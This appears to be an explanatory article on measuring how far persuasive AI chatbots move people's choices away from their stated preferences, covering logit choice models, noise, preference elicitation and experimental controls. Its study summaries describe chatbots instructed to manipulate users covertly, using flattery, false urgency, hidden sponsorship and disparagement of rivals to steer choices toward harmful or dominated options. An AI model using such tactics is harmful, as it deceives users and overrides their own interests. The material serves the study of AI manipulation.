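# Measuring how far persuasive AI systems shift human choices away from stated preferences

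## Preferences, choices and noise: what is being measured

A persuasive AI system is a conversational system that someone has instructed or trained to favour one option over the others. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who asks AI models for help with diagnosis and treatment, when the company behind each model also makes one of the drugs. Each model is then a persuader, and its company's drug is the promoted option. To measure such a system's influence, researchers can ask people what they prefer, let them talk to the system, and record what they choose. The gap between the stated preference and the choice is only a rough measure of persuasion, because people choose somewhat inconsistently even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Economists and psychologists have long described that inconsistency with choice models that contain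 a noise parameter, and a term for the persuader's influence can be added to these models.

Suppose a woman tells an interviewer that she prefers health plan A to health plan B, then talks to a chatbot that promotes B and signs up for B. She may have learned from the chatbot that her doctor does not accept plan A. The chatbot may instead have swayed her with flattery or repetition, without telling her anything relevant to which plan suited her. A long conversation about deductibles may have left her too confused to tell the plans apart, so that she picked one more or less at random. Or the chatbot may have made no difference, because her preference for A was slight and on some days she would have chosen B anyway.

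A single choice of B doesn't show whether she learned something, was swayed, was confused, or would have chosen B that day anyway. A choice model fitted to many people's choices can separate some of these explanations. Learning and being swayed both raise the value she puts on B compared with A, so separating them requires other evidence, such as whether the chatbot's claims were true. Confusion makes her choice depend less on the value of either plan. The days on which she would have chosen B anyway are part of the noise in her choices that existed before the chatbot started.

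### Preference and utility

The woman's answer to the interviewer is her stated preference: what a person reports preferring, by rating, ranking or hypothetical choice, before the AI tries to persuade them. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a choice. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938, and object that people make choices they admit are suboptimal. The idea also creates a problem for studying persuasion. If people by definition prefer whatever they choose, then the woman preferred B when she signed, and there is no gap between her preference and her choice to measure. Researchers therefore need to record the stated preference separately, before the persuasion begins.

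Utility is a number that an analyst assigns to each option so that the preferred option gets the higher number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that a utility function can represent any ordering of outcomes that obeys certain axioms of rationality. If plan A has utility 3 for the woman and plan B has utility 2, A has a utility advantage of 1. Only this difference matters in what follows, so adding ten to both utilities would change nothing.

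Someone who always took the option with the highest utility would choose A every time. Random utility models loosen this by giving each option j an error as well:

U_j = u_j + ε_j

Here u_j is the part of the utility that the analyst has measured or modelled, and ε_j is everything else that affects the choice at that moment. The person picks the option with the highest total. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) credits this construction to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 modelled the errors ε_j as normally distributed.

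### The logit formula

The logit choice model comes from a different assumption about the errors. Suppose that they are independent of one another and that all of them follow the same extreme-value distribution, also known as the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of an error no larger than x is

Pr(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx)).

The curve is a lopsided bell with a longer right tail. Its standard deviation is about 1.28/β, so a large β means small errors. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* derives choice probabilities from this distribution in a few steps.

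The woman chooses A when u_A + ε_A exceeds u_B + ε_B, which is to say when ε_B − ε_A is smaller than u_A − u_B. The difference between two independent extreme-value errors with the same β has a logistic distribution: it falls below x with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βx)). Putting u_A − u_B in place of x gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B))) = exp(βu_A) / (exp(βu_A) + exp(βu_B)).

With more than two options, option a wins if it beats the best of its rivals. The highest of several independent extreme-value utilities with the same β is again an extreme-value variable with that β, located at (1/β) ln Σ exp(βu_j), where the sum runs over the rivals. The contest is therefore still between two, and the two-option formula turns into

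P(a) = exp(βu_a) / Σ exp(βu_j),

with the sum now running over all the options. The step needs every error to have the same β.

With a utility advantage of 1 for plan A, the woman chooses at random when β = 0, picking A 50% of the time. According to the formula, she picks A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. So even without using the chatbot, more than one in four people with exactly her preferences would choose plan B at β = 1, and about one in twenty would at β = 3.

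Choices alone do not determine β. In a companion note on the parameter, Bierlaire points out that β and utility enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers usually set β to 1 and let the utilities absorb the scale. Reversing the sign of both also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish a person who tries to get what she wants from one who tries to avoid it. A fitted β is meaningful only when the utilities come from a source other than the choices it has to explain, and in a persuasion experiment the stated preferences can be that source.

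The logit formula also assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer, which matters once there are three options. McFadden illustrates the problem with a pony and a bicycle, between which people are on average indifferent. If a second bicycle that differs only in colour is added, the formula gives each of the three a third of the choices. One would instead expect half the people to keep choosing the pony and the rest to split between the bicycles. This problem cannot arise in a study with two plans, but it will in one that offers the promoted option alongside a near-copy of it.

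### Where the formula came from, and why β has so many names

In early perception experiments, subjects judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder, and made more mistakes as the difference narrowed. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce assumed that the relative odds of choosing between two options stay the same when more options become available, and deduced that the probability of choosing each option must be proportional to some scale value for that option. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, note two drawbacks of using payoffs directly as the scale values: the rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and its probabilities change when the same constant is added to every payoff. Using exponentials of the payoffs removes both drawbacks and allows a noise parameter to be included.

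Block and Marschak introduced the results of Thurstone and Luce to economics in 1960, as McFadden records in his survey, and logit models with several options already existed when he published *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* in 1974. According to the Nobel Prize (2000) background paper on his work, his new contribution was to derive the formula from an economic theory of how a population of utility-maximising people chooses. He also tied the utilities to things an analyst can observe. For a choice between car and bus, these might be travel time and cost, and the analyst estimates their weights from people's choices. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied statistical choice models to game theory, where an option's value depends on what other people do. Players in their model respond to expected utility with errors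 and assume that the others do too. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the logit version to data from a variety of experiments, and "quantal response" is now a common name for logit choice in models of persuasion.

β has different names because the fields disagree about where the randomness in choice comes from. The Nobel Prize background paper contrasts psychologists such as Thurstone and Luce, who saw choice as probabilistic by nature, with economists, who see each person's choice as deterministic and the analyst as lacking information about it. To an economist, β describes the spread of what the analyst failed to observe, and is usually called "scale". Goeree and colleagues write λ and call it "precision". In *The physics of (ir)rational choice*, Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2019) take their model from the physics of magnets, where β is the inverse temperature, and interpret it as the consistency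 of a person's choices. Machine-learning researchers mostly want to infer people's goals from their behaviour, so they treat departures from the best action as mistakes. They speak of "Boltzmann rationality" and call β the rationality parameter.

The symbol μ is easy to misread because its meaning varies between papers. Bierlaire's μ is β, but in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005), μ multiplies the errors and so equals 1/β.

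"Rationality" is the most misleading of these names. McFadden observes that one person who draws fresh utilities for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but differing utilities who choose once each. An experiment that records a single choice per participant therefore mixes inconsistency within people with unmeasured differences between them. If the researcher asks better questions about participants' budgets and doctors, β will rise even though nobody has become more rational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that real departures from the best choice are often systematic, as when people respond to how someone frames an option or anchor on the first number they hear. Because random errors with the same distribution for every option favour none of them, the model needs a separate term, the utility shift δ, to represent persuasion towards a particular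 option.

### Log-odds

The natural unit for such a shift is the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of making a given choice. A probability of 50% is 0 in log-odds, 73% is 1, 88% is 2 and 95% is 3. Probabilities below 50% give negative values, so 27% is −1.

In a logit model with two options, the log-odds of choosing A are β(u_A − u_B). With more options, they are βu_A minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(βu) over the other options. Adding a fixed amount to an option's utility therefore adds a fixed amount to its log-odds, wherever the person started. The change in percentage points, however, depends on the starting probability. An increase of one unit in log-odds takes one person from 50% to 73%, a gain of 23 points, and another from 95% to 98%, a gain of 3. If a persuader had the same effect on both people's log-odds, the effect in percentage points would seem far larger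 for the person who was undecided.

### The assumption of persuader-independent noise

Any figure for the distance between stated preference and choice depends on what happens to the noise during persuasion. Persuader-independent noise is the assumption that β and the distribution of the random errors are the same whoever is persuading, whatever they say and whichever option they promote. Let p stand for the persuader, m for the message and r for the promoted option, and let F be the distribution of the errors. Then

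β(p, m, r) = β and F(ε | p, m, r) = F(ε), for every p, m and r.

Where the comparison is with people who met no persuader, "nobody" counts as one of the values of p.

Suppose everyone in a large group is like the woman, with a utility advantage of 1 for plan A and β = 3. Without the chatbot, 95% of them choose A. After talking to it, 73% do, so the log-odds of choosing A have fallen from 3 to 1. If β is still 3, the chatbot has added 2 log-odds to plan B, or two thirds of a unit of utility. But if the conversation confused people and β fell to 1, the chatbot has added nothing to B. People value the two plans exactly as they did before, but choose between them less carefully. Any β between 1 and 3 is also consistent with the 73%, with a shift of β − 1 log-odds. An analyst who reports a shift of 2 is therefore assuming that β didn't change, which can't be tested with the choice shares alone.

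If fewer than half the group had chosen A, a fall in β alone could not have explained it, because in the logit model the option with the higher utility is always chosen at least half the time. That inference holds only if the errors have the same distribution for both plans. Goeree and colleagues give a counterexample in their 2005 paper. One option has a payoff of 1 and the other a payoff of 2. The error on the better option is always 0. The error on the worse one is +2 with probability p and −2p/(1 − p) otherwise, so it averages zero. The worse option is then chosen with probability p, which can be any value below 1. At p = 0.9, the rare error is −18, and nine people in ten choose the worse option although its average utility is still 1. The assumption therefore has to cover the whole distribution of the errors as well as β.

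Theorists of persuasion have built the assumption into their models. In *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, Feng, Ho and Tang (2022) model a sender who knows the true state of the world and a receiver who does not. The receiver sees a signal, updates her beliefs and chooses by the logit formula. Her "bounded rationality level" β is the same for every sender and signal, so the sender can influence her choice only by changing her beliefs. Collina and colleagues likewise model a user who talks to several AI systems and, in one version, chooses by quantal response. Both groups wanted a choice rule for proving theorems, and did not fit β to the choices of people whom an AI had tried to persuade.

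One of Feng and colleagues' theorems shows that when the sender's payoff depends only on what the receiver does, the sender's best strategy reveals less information to a receiver with a higher β. This is a problem for experimenters, because a persuader that adapts to its audience would send different messages to more and less consistent people. Message and noise would then be correlated in the data even if no message changed anyone's β. Messages may well change β too. Kruis and colleagues suggest that time pressure and the importance of a decision could change it, and a chatbot can create time pressure by telling a customer that an offer ends tonight.

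## Recording what people prefer before the AI speaks

The record of a person's preferences must at least rank the options, so that a researcher can see whether the final choice differs from the one the person preferred. Fitting β also requires knowing how much more the person prefers one option to another.

### Ways of recording a preference

The quickest method is to show people the options and ask them to rate each one, say from 1 to 10. If the woman choosing between health plans gives plan A an 8 and plan B a 6, the analyst can treat the difference of 2 as how much more utility A gives her. Ratings therefore show how strongly she prefers A. But people use scales differently, so one person's 8 and 6 may express the same strength of preference as another's 9 and 3, and a single β for both will then fit neither well. People also sometimes give two options the same rating.

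Ranking the options avoids differences in how people use a rating scale, but it doesn't record how strongly they prefer one option to another. A woman who barely prefers A to B and a woman who would never consider B give the same ranking. With several options, the analyst can treat a ranking as a series of choices (the best of all, then the best of the rest, and so on) and fit a logit model to it. The estimated utilities are then scaled relative to the noise in people's rankings.

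A researcher can also ask how much the woman cares about each attribute of a plan, such as the premium, the deductible and the choice of doctors, and compute the utilities:

u_j = Σ w_k x_jk

Here w_k is the weight she gives to attribute k, and x_jk is how much of it plan j offers. This way she doesn't have to commit to a plan before she talks to the chatbot. If she then learns a fact, such as that her doctor does not accept plan A, the analyst can recompute her utilities, which helps separate learning from being swayed. But the analyst has to assume that the list of attributes is complete, that the weights are right, and that she judges a plan by adding up its weighted attributes.

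In a hypothetical choice experiment, a participant chooses between invented plans whose attributes vary from question to question, and the analyst uses her choices to estimate how much weight she gives each attribute. Choosing between plans resembles the later decision more closely than rating does, and her inconsistencies give a first estimate of the noise in her choices, but this method takes many more questions than rating.

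*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares choices with written instructions as records of what people prefer. Participants chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and later chose from 13 new but similar pairs. Any of these decisions could determine a bonus, and nobody tried to persuade the participants. Ellis and Huang had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predict each person's later choices from either their first 13 choices or their instructions. Across 267 people, it was right 74% of the time from the choices and 71% from the instructions, compared with 65% when it had no information about the person. A conventional model of attitudes to risk with logit errors, fitted to each person's first 13 choices, was right 75% of the time.

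Choices had only a small advantage over written instructions, and it seems to come from the difficulty of writing preferences down. When Claude wrote the instructions from the person's choices, accuracy rose to 73%. Two well-chosen lottery questions were enough to match the written instructions. Choices were the better record for 46% of people and written instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Participants wrote free text and could look back at their choices while writing, so the result does not show how well ratings would have done.

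The experimenter can also fix the payoffs by telling participants what to value and paying them for choosing accordingly. The utilities are then known without a survey. But the experiment measures how far a persuader moves people from an instruction, which they may hold to more or less firmly than a preference of their own. An option that is worse for everybody, such as an investment fund with the same holdings as its rival but higher fees, provides an objective benchmark without asking participants to role-play.

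### How asking changes the answer

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice has consequences. People commonly say they would pay more for something than they do pay when the money is their own. The woman might say in an interview that she prefers a generous plan with a high premium, then sign up for the cheap one when she has to pay. If the chatbot was promoting the cheap plan, it would seem to have persuaded her.

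A researcher can estimate this bias by giving a separate group the same interview and real choice without the chatbot. Making the final choice hypothetical too would remove the mismatch, but people lose nothing by going over a hypothetical budget, so their choices may be easier for a persuader to shift.

People may have no settled preference to record until someone asks for it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how people construct preferences while answering. People favour a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, although the two contain the same information. Their answers also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. Someone who has never compared health plans may build a preference around premiums if the interviewer mentions them first. A researcher who asks for ratings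 before the conversation and a choice after it could therefore find reversals that the AI did not cause.

Asking first may also strengthen the preference. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people who had made a choice came to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. The woman may also stick to plan A because she has told an interviewer that she prefers it. Either way, the chatbot would move her less than if she had not been asked, and the measured utility shift would be too small. The fitted β might also be too high, since she would follow her recorded preference more closely than usual. Kanwal and Tran's position paper reports no experiment of its own, so it does not estimate the size of this consistency effect in conversations with an AI.

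Researchers could measure how much being asked about preferences affects later choices by questioning a random half of the participants before the AI speaks and comparing the final choices of the two halves. Asking which attributes participants value instead of what they plan to choose, or asking several days earlier, should weaken this effect, though preferences may change for other reasons over several days.

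### First choices that contradict the survey

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) computed the utility of each option from its attributes, then checked these utilities against what people chose before any persuasion. They wanted to know whether a language model plans its persuasion around what the other person knows and wants. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals, each of which raises, lowers or does not affect three attributes. In the AI policy scenario, for example, the attributes are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them.

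The persuader knew all nine effects, and the target knew only five. Moore and colleagues arranged each game so that the target should prefer one proposal at first and another with full information. The target should prefer the promoted option only after learning two particular facts without the rest. The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in half the conditions, and had to ask or guess in the others. The persuaders were people and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

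In the first experiment, the target was a "rational bot", a program that answered questions truthfully and changed its choice only when new facts changed its calculations. In the second, Moore and colleagues told human targets what to like and dislike, and paid them a $1 bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. In the third, the targets were people with their own values. Beforehand, they used a five-point scale in a survey to say whether they would prefer each attribute to increase or decrease. The researchers coded any wish for an increase as +1, any wish for a decrease as −1 and "stayed the same" as 0. They then summed over a proposal's known effects to get its utility for that person.

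Human targets chose a proposal before they received any message. Moore and colleagues excluded games in which this first choice was not the proposal with the highest utility. In the table, success means that the target in a remaining game chose the promoted proposal at the end.

| Target | Persuader | Success, target's values hidden | Success, values shown | Games excluded, hidden | Games excluded, shown |
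|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% | – | – |
| | o3 | 6% | 65% | – | – |
| People, assigned values | People | 34% | 35% | 55% | 39% |
| | o3 | 51% | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| People, own values | People | 37% | 54% | 45% | 52% |
| | o3 | 43% | 94% | 72% | 78% |

o3 did well against the bot only when it could see the bot's values, but it did much better against people, even when it had to guess their values. Moore and colleagues also worked out what the bot would have chosen if it had read each conversation with a human target. In the third experiment, o3 succeeded in 66% of games overall but would have persuaded the bot in only 12%. For human persuaders, the figures were 45% and 4%. Moore and colleagues suggest that the persuaders changed how much people cared about the attributes, as well as what people knew.

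The exclusions make that hard to establish. In the third experiment, 224 of the 370 completed games failed the check, so the survey answers predicted the target's first choice in only 39% of completed games. Random guessing among the three proposals would have been right 33% of the time. The targets could see a summary of their survey answers on screen throughout, which should have helped them choose consistently.

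Part of the problem is probably due to the coding, which gives the same +1 to someone who wants development to speed up a lot and someone who wants it a little faster. The sums also count an unknown effect as zero, though a cautious person might assume the worst. But a poor survey can't be the whole explanation, because the first choice was still not the best one in 182 of 366 games where the researchers assigned the values instead of using a survey.

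Moore and colleagues did not calculate β, but these counts are enough for a rough estimate. Because all the utilities are whole numbers, the best proposal beats each rival by at least 1. If it beats both by exactly 1, the logit formula puts the probability of choosing it at exp(β)/(exp(β) + 2). Matching this to the 50% who chose it under assigned values gives β = 0.70, and matching it to the 39% who chose it under their own values gives β = 0.27. If the advantage were larger, both estimates would be smaller. They also depend on everyone having the same β, so they don't measure how individuals differ.

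The exclusions also changed o3's advantage over human persuaders in the third experiment. They raised it from 1.4 to 2.7 log-odds when the target's values were shown, and lowered it from 0.9 to 0.3 when the values were hidden. The o3 figures after exclusions are based on only 18 and 23 games. But the full set of completed games can include people who chose the promoted option before the first message and so didn't need to be persuaded.

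### Ratings before and after a conversation

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, recorded initial preferences as ratings. They gave 233 people either a financial task, such as buying a fitness tracker, or an emotional one, such as dealing with criticism at work. In each of three scenarios, participants read a scripted request and four possible responses, one designed to be the best and three designed to be harmful in different ways. The financial options included a product well over the budget and a cheap one with subscription fees that mounted up.

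Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All the agents were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral agent had instructions to help the user. The manipulative agent had a hidden instruction to promote one harmful option. A third agent had the same instruction and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

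Sabour and colleagues treated each person's highest-rated option as their likely choice. They recorded a negative shift when someone moved from the best option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. They recorded a positive shift when someone moved to the best option, or stopped rating harmful options equally with it.

| Task | Agent | Negative shifts | Positive shifts | Mean rating of promoted option | Mean rating of best option |
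|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 5.53 → 5.74 | 6.22 → 7.22 |
| | Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 5.54 → 7.04 | 6.41 → 5.81 |
| | Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 5.89 → 7.55 | 6.49 → 5.15 |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 6.11 → 5.82 | 7.22 → 8.25 |
| | Manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% | 5.75 → 7.19 | 6.88 → 6.71 |
| | Manipulative, with tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 5.99 → 6.61 | 7.39 → 7.11 |

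(The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for negative shifts with the manipulative and neutral agents in the financial task. The figures here come from its results section.)

The manipulative agents had a large effect by either measure. In the financial task, among people who talked to the plain manipulative agent, the promoted option began 0.87 points behind the best one and ended 1.23 points ahead, a gain of 2.10. Among those who talked to the neutral agent, it lost 0.79 points relative to the best option. The two agents' effects therefore differed by about 2.9 points, as they did in the emotional task. The list of tactics raised this difference to 3.8 in the financial task and lowered it to 2.2 in the emotional one, but barely changed the share of negative shifts.

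These shifts are in rating points and cannot be converted into log-odds, because participants never chose anything after the conversation. The analysis treats the top-rated option as the choice, which assumes that people always choose what they rate highest (an infinite β). A separate choice at the end, with some consequence attached, would have allowed an estimate of how closely choices followed the ratings.

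### How often people depart from their own statements unprompted

Sabour and colleagues did not include a group that rated the options twice without a conversation. With the neutral agent, people's top-rated option changed in 60% of financial cases and 41% of emotional ones. Good advice must explain some of these shifts, because most of those in the emotional task were towards the best option. But nearly half of the financial shifts were negative. The researchers suspect biases in the underlying model, and some people may have rated the options differently the second time even without a conversation.

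A repeat measurement without persuasion would separate these explanations. It gives the unprompted departure rate, the share of people who state one preference and later choose something else when nobody has tried to persuade them. In the logit model, this rate depends on β and on how exact the statement was. If the woman with a utility advantage of 1 for plan A reports her preference exactly, her later choice will contradict it 27% of the time at β = 1. If her statement is as noisy as her choice, the two will disagree 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). At β = 3, these figures are 5% and 9%.

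Suppose 45% of people who said they preferred A sign up for B after talking to the chatbot. If 39% would have done so anyway, the chatbot accounts for 6 percentage points, but if 9% would have, it accounts for 36.

The persuasion game also makes no allowance for people who would have changed their minds by themselves. Moore and colleagues compared their success rates with a baseline of 7.5%, which is how often a persuader who disclosed six facts at random would win over the rational bot. With β = 0.70, the rough figure for assigned values, about 25% of targets would pick the promoted option if they chose again without a conversation. Human persuaders who could not see the target's values succeeded 34% of the time. But the targets who passed the check may have been the attentive ones, who would have made the same choice again every time, so the unprompted rate could be close to zero. A control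 group that chose twice without a conversation would have shown the actual rate.

Ellis and Huang's best predictions of people's later choices between lotteries were wrong about a quarter of the time, even with money at stake. Most of the errors came from pairs of lotteries that were close in value or that tend to produce inconsistent choices. Where one lottery was plainly better, predictions from past choices were right 99% of the time. The overall error rate doesn't measure how often people departed from their earlier preferences, because the second set of lotteries was similar but not identical to the first, and the prediction methods had faults of their own. Still, it suggests that people who are nearly indifferent will often depart from their earlier preferences without any prompting, so an experiment needs a repeat measurement for the exact options it uses.

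The repeat measurement without persuasion should use the same questions, delay and kind of final choice as in the persuasion group, so that the results are comparable. If it comes too soon, people will remember their answers and repeat them, and the rate of departures from stated preferences will look too low. With three or more options, the researcher also has to count departures towards the promoted option separately, because only those resemble successful persuasion.

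### Why error in the recorded utilities lowers β

Errors in recorded preferences make people look less consistent than they are. Suppose a group's recorded utility advantage for plan A is 1, and β = 3. If the record is exact for everyone, 95% choose A. But if the true advantage is 2 for half the group and 0 for the other half, the record is right only on average. The first half nearly always choose A and the second half choose it 50% of the time, so 75% of the group choose it. An analyst who uses the recorded value of 1 will then estimate β at about 1.1, although everyone chose with β = 3.

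Random error in the answers lowers β in another way too. Let d be the true difference in utility and r = d + e the recorded one, where the error e averages zero and is unrelated to d. A person with a very high r probably has a positive error, so the true difference tends to be smaller than the recorded one. If d and e are both normally distributed, with variances σ² and τ² and d centred on zero, the average true difference among people who recorded r is ρr, where

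ρ = σ² / (σ² + τ²).

This ρ is the reliability of the record, and it is 1 when there is no error. The true differences still vary around ρr, with variance ρτ². Averaging the logit formula over that variation gives, to a close approximation,

fitted β ≈ ρβ / √(1 + (π/8)β²ρτ²).

The ρ in the numerator corrects for the exaggerated differences. The square root comes from mixing people with different true utilities, as in the group where half had no preference. Both reduce the fitted β. If the error varies as much as the true differences do (σ² = τ² = 1), then ρ is 0.5, and a true β of 3 is fitted as 0.9. Even people who always chose the better option would have a fitted β of only about 1.1.

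Systematic error can work in the other direction. If everyone's ratings understate the true differences by half, the fitted β doubles to compensate.

The two rough figures from the persuasion game fit this pattern. The figure was 0.70 with assigned values, which contain no survey error, and 0.27 with values from the coarse survey. Different people took part in the two experiments, so survey error may not explain all of the drop.

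The analyst can estimate ρ by having people rate the same options twice without persuasion and correlating the two sets of recorded differences, provided the errors in the two ratings are independent. If people remember their first answers, the correlation will be too high and the analyst will correct β too little. The preference records also have to be equally good across groups. If one group answers the preference survey carefully and another rushes through it, the careful group will have the higher fitted β even if both groups choose equally consistently.

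## Experiments that isolate the AI's effect on choices

Recording people's preferences and choices without any persuasion shows how often they change their minds on their own. To measure how much an AI adds, a researcher has to compare people it tried to persuade with similar people it did not. The choice of comparison group matters because a conversation can change a decision in ways unrelated to the option the AI promotes.

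### Comparison groups

The simplest comparison group gets no advice. If people are randomly assigned to talk to the chatbot or get no advice, any difference in the share who choose plan B, beyond sampling error, is due to the conversation. But the conversation also takes time, makes people think about deductibles, and tells them facts that an unbiased adviser would have mentioned too, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the chatbot promoting plan B.

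To isolate the effect of persuasion, the researcher needs a comparison group that has a neutral conversation with a chatbot. If the chatbot talks about something unrelated, comparing the groups removes the effects of chatting and of the time it takes. If it discusses the options without favouring any of them, the comparison also removes the effect of ordinary help.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, included a group of nearly this kind. They asked 2,012 American eBook readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, and randomly designated one in five of the books each person saw as "sponsored". One group used an ordinary search page that listed the sponsored books first. The other groups talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time and ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In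 the placement group, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but described all the books neutrally. In the persuasion group, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. Two more groups used modified versions of the persuasive chatbot. One version came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and the other had instructions to conceal its intent.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
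|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with intent concealed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The difference between the search page and the placement chatbot could be due to chance. The instruction to persuade added another 34 points, with no significant differences between the five models. The placement group let Salvi and colleagues separate the effect of the sales pitch from the effect of having a chatbot choose books for people.

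The warning and labels made no significant difference. Instructing the chatbot to conceal its intent lowered the rate of sponsored choices by about 20 points, apparently because it had to treat the other books more fairly. When it persuaded openly, its descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books, compared with 29 words when it concealed its intent. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot raised doubts about the other books or described them perfunctorily. This is only a correlation, because the models adapted their tactics to each reader. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled and concealed versions as a second study in February 2026, a few weeks after the other three, so comparing them with those three assumes that the two samples were alike.

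Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Accuracy was low mainly because few people noticed any bias. In the persuasion group, only 22% reported any, but 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

Some control groups also see persuasive material. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or read about it on digital flip cards. Both the chatbot and the cards favoured one side. The results therefore show the chatbot's effect relative to the cards, and this difference could be small even if both had a large effect. In the supplement task, one version of the chatbot strengthened people's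 existing preferences less often than the cards did. That version may still have had an effect, but the study didn't measure how many people would have changed without either the chatbot or the cards.

### Letting chance choose the promoted option

If the chatbot promotes plan B to everyone, its effect is hard to separate from the effect of discussing B at length. Reversed promotion solves this problem by randomly choosing whether the chatbot promotes A or B to each person. Tiredness, useful facts and the popularity of each plan then affect both groups about equally, so promotion must explain any difference in how many choose B. It also helps to separate persuasion from noise, because the two groups will choose B equally often if the conversation only confuses people. They will differ only if people move towards the plan promoted to them.

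*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind, run in January 2024 with GPT-4. In it, 528 people in the UK chatted with the AI for ten minutes about two novels by Haruki Murakami and said which they would buy. *Norwegian Wood* was chosen by 70% of people when the chatbot promoted it and by 34% when the chatbot promoted *Kafka on the Shore*. Werner and colleagues left out a neutral group on the grounds that its result would always fall in the middle of the other two. If promotion works in both directions, the neutral result should fall between them, but not necessarily halfway, so without that group the experiment can't show whether the chatbot was better at selling one novel than the other.

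Randomly choosing which products to sponsor can also isolate the AI's effect when there are many options. Because chance picks the sponsored books, they are on average no better than the rest, and people who ignored sponsorship would choose one about 20% of the time. In the persuasion group, 61.2% chose one, which is strong evidence that promotion changed choices. But this comparison with chance doesn't measure how far promotion moved anyone from a stated preference, because Salvi and colleagues did not ask readers to rate the books before the chatbot described them. Some who chose a sponsored book may have given up one they liked better, some may have been indifferent, and some would have chosen it anyway.

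An option that is worse for everybody provides another benchmark. In Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same made-up share index. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone who invests x units per period, the final value is

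(x − purchase fee) × (1 − percentage fee) × index growth.

Index growth is the same for both funds, so A is better when 0.91(x − 2) exceeds 0.97(x − 6), which is true for any x below 66.7. Above that, B is better. The ranking doesn't depend on how the index performs or how people feel about risk, so one fund is dominated, meaning it pays less in every case. Participants' earnings depended on their choices.

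With no advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The other groups consulted a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or a human adviser, and the adviser promoted a randomly assigned fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
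| Chatbot, presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Human, lay | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Human, professional | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

Compared with no advice, the neutrally presented chatbot raised the share of investors who chose the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 percentage points when it promoted the other. Telling investors that the bank might profit from their choice made no significant difference.

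"Neutral" here describes only how Greubel and colleagues presented the chatbot, which still promoted a fund. No participant talked to a chatbot that promoted neither fund. Such a chatbot would probably have recommended the better one, because GPT-5 mini identified it in 99% of 1,000 test cases when asked to. Part of the 23.6-point gain may therefore come from ordinary help, but such help can't explain the 29.3-point loss.

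Greubel and colleagues ran the groups one after another in April and May 2026, because some participants had to be paired live. They therefore randomized which fund an adviser promoted, but not whether a participant had an adviser or what kind. Participants' characteristics differed somewhat between groups, and adjusting for this changes the two effects to +21.6 and −30.2 points.

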